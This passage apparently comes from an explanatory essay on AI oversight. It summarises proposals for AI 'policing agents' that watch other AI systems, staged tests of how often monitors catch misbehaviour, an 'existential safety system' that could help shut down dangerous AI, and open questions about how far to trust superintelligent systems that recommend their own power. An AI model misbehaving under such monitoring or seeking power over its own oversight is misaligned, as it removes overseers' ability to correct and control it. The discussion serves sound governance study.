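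Other recent proposals would use AI to monitor AI. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) suggests "policing agents" that watch other AI systems in real time and intervene when their behaviour crosses a set threshold of risk. It acknowledges that abnormal behaviour is hard to define in opaque systems, and that the policing agents could also be abused. Watching software avoids some of the problems of watching people. Developers can give the same AI system thousands of staged opportunities to misbehave and count how often the monitor catches it, and they can pause the system without imprisoning anyone. Privacy is still a problem if the monitored system handles someone's email or medical records.

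*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an "existential safety system", a partly automated organisation that protects the whole world. It might, for example, help issue shutdown commands to dangerous AI systems. The paper warns that an organisation with that much influence could do great harm if someone misused it.

How much power such bodies would need is still unsettled. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how little intervention in other countries, such as AI-enabled surveillance, would be enough to keep the world stable. It suggests that if a US national project to build advanced AI succeeded, people could leave the question to future superintelligent systems. But they would first have to decide how far to trust those systems, and a system's own recommendation about how much power it should have would be poor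 evidence for that decision.
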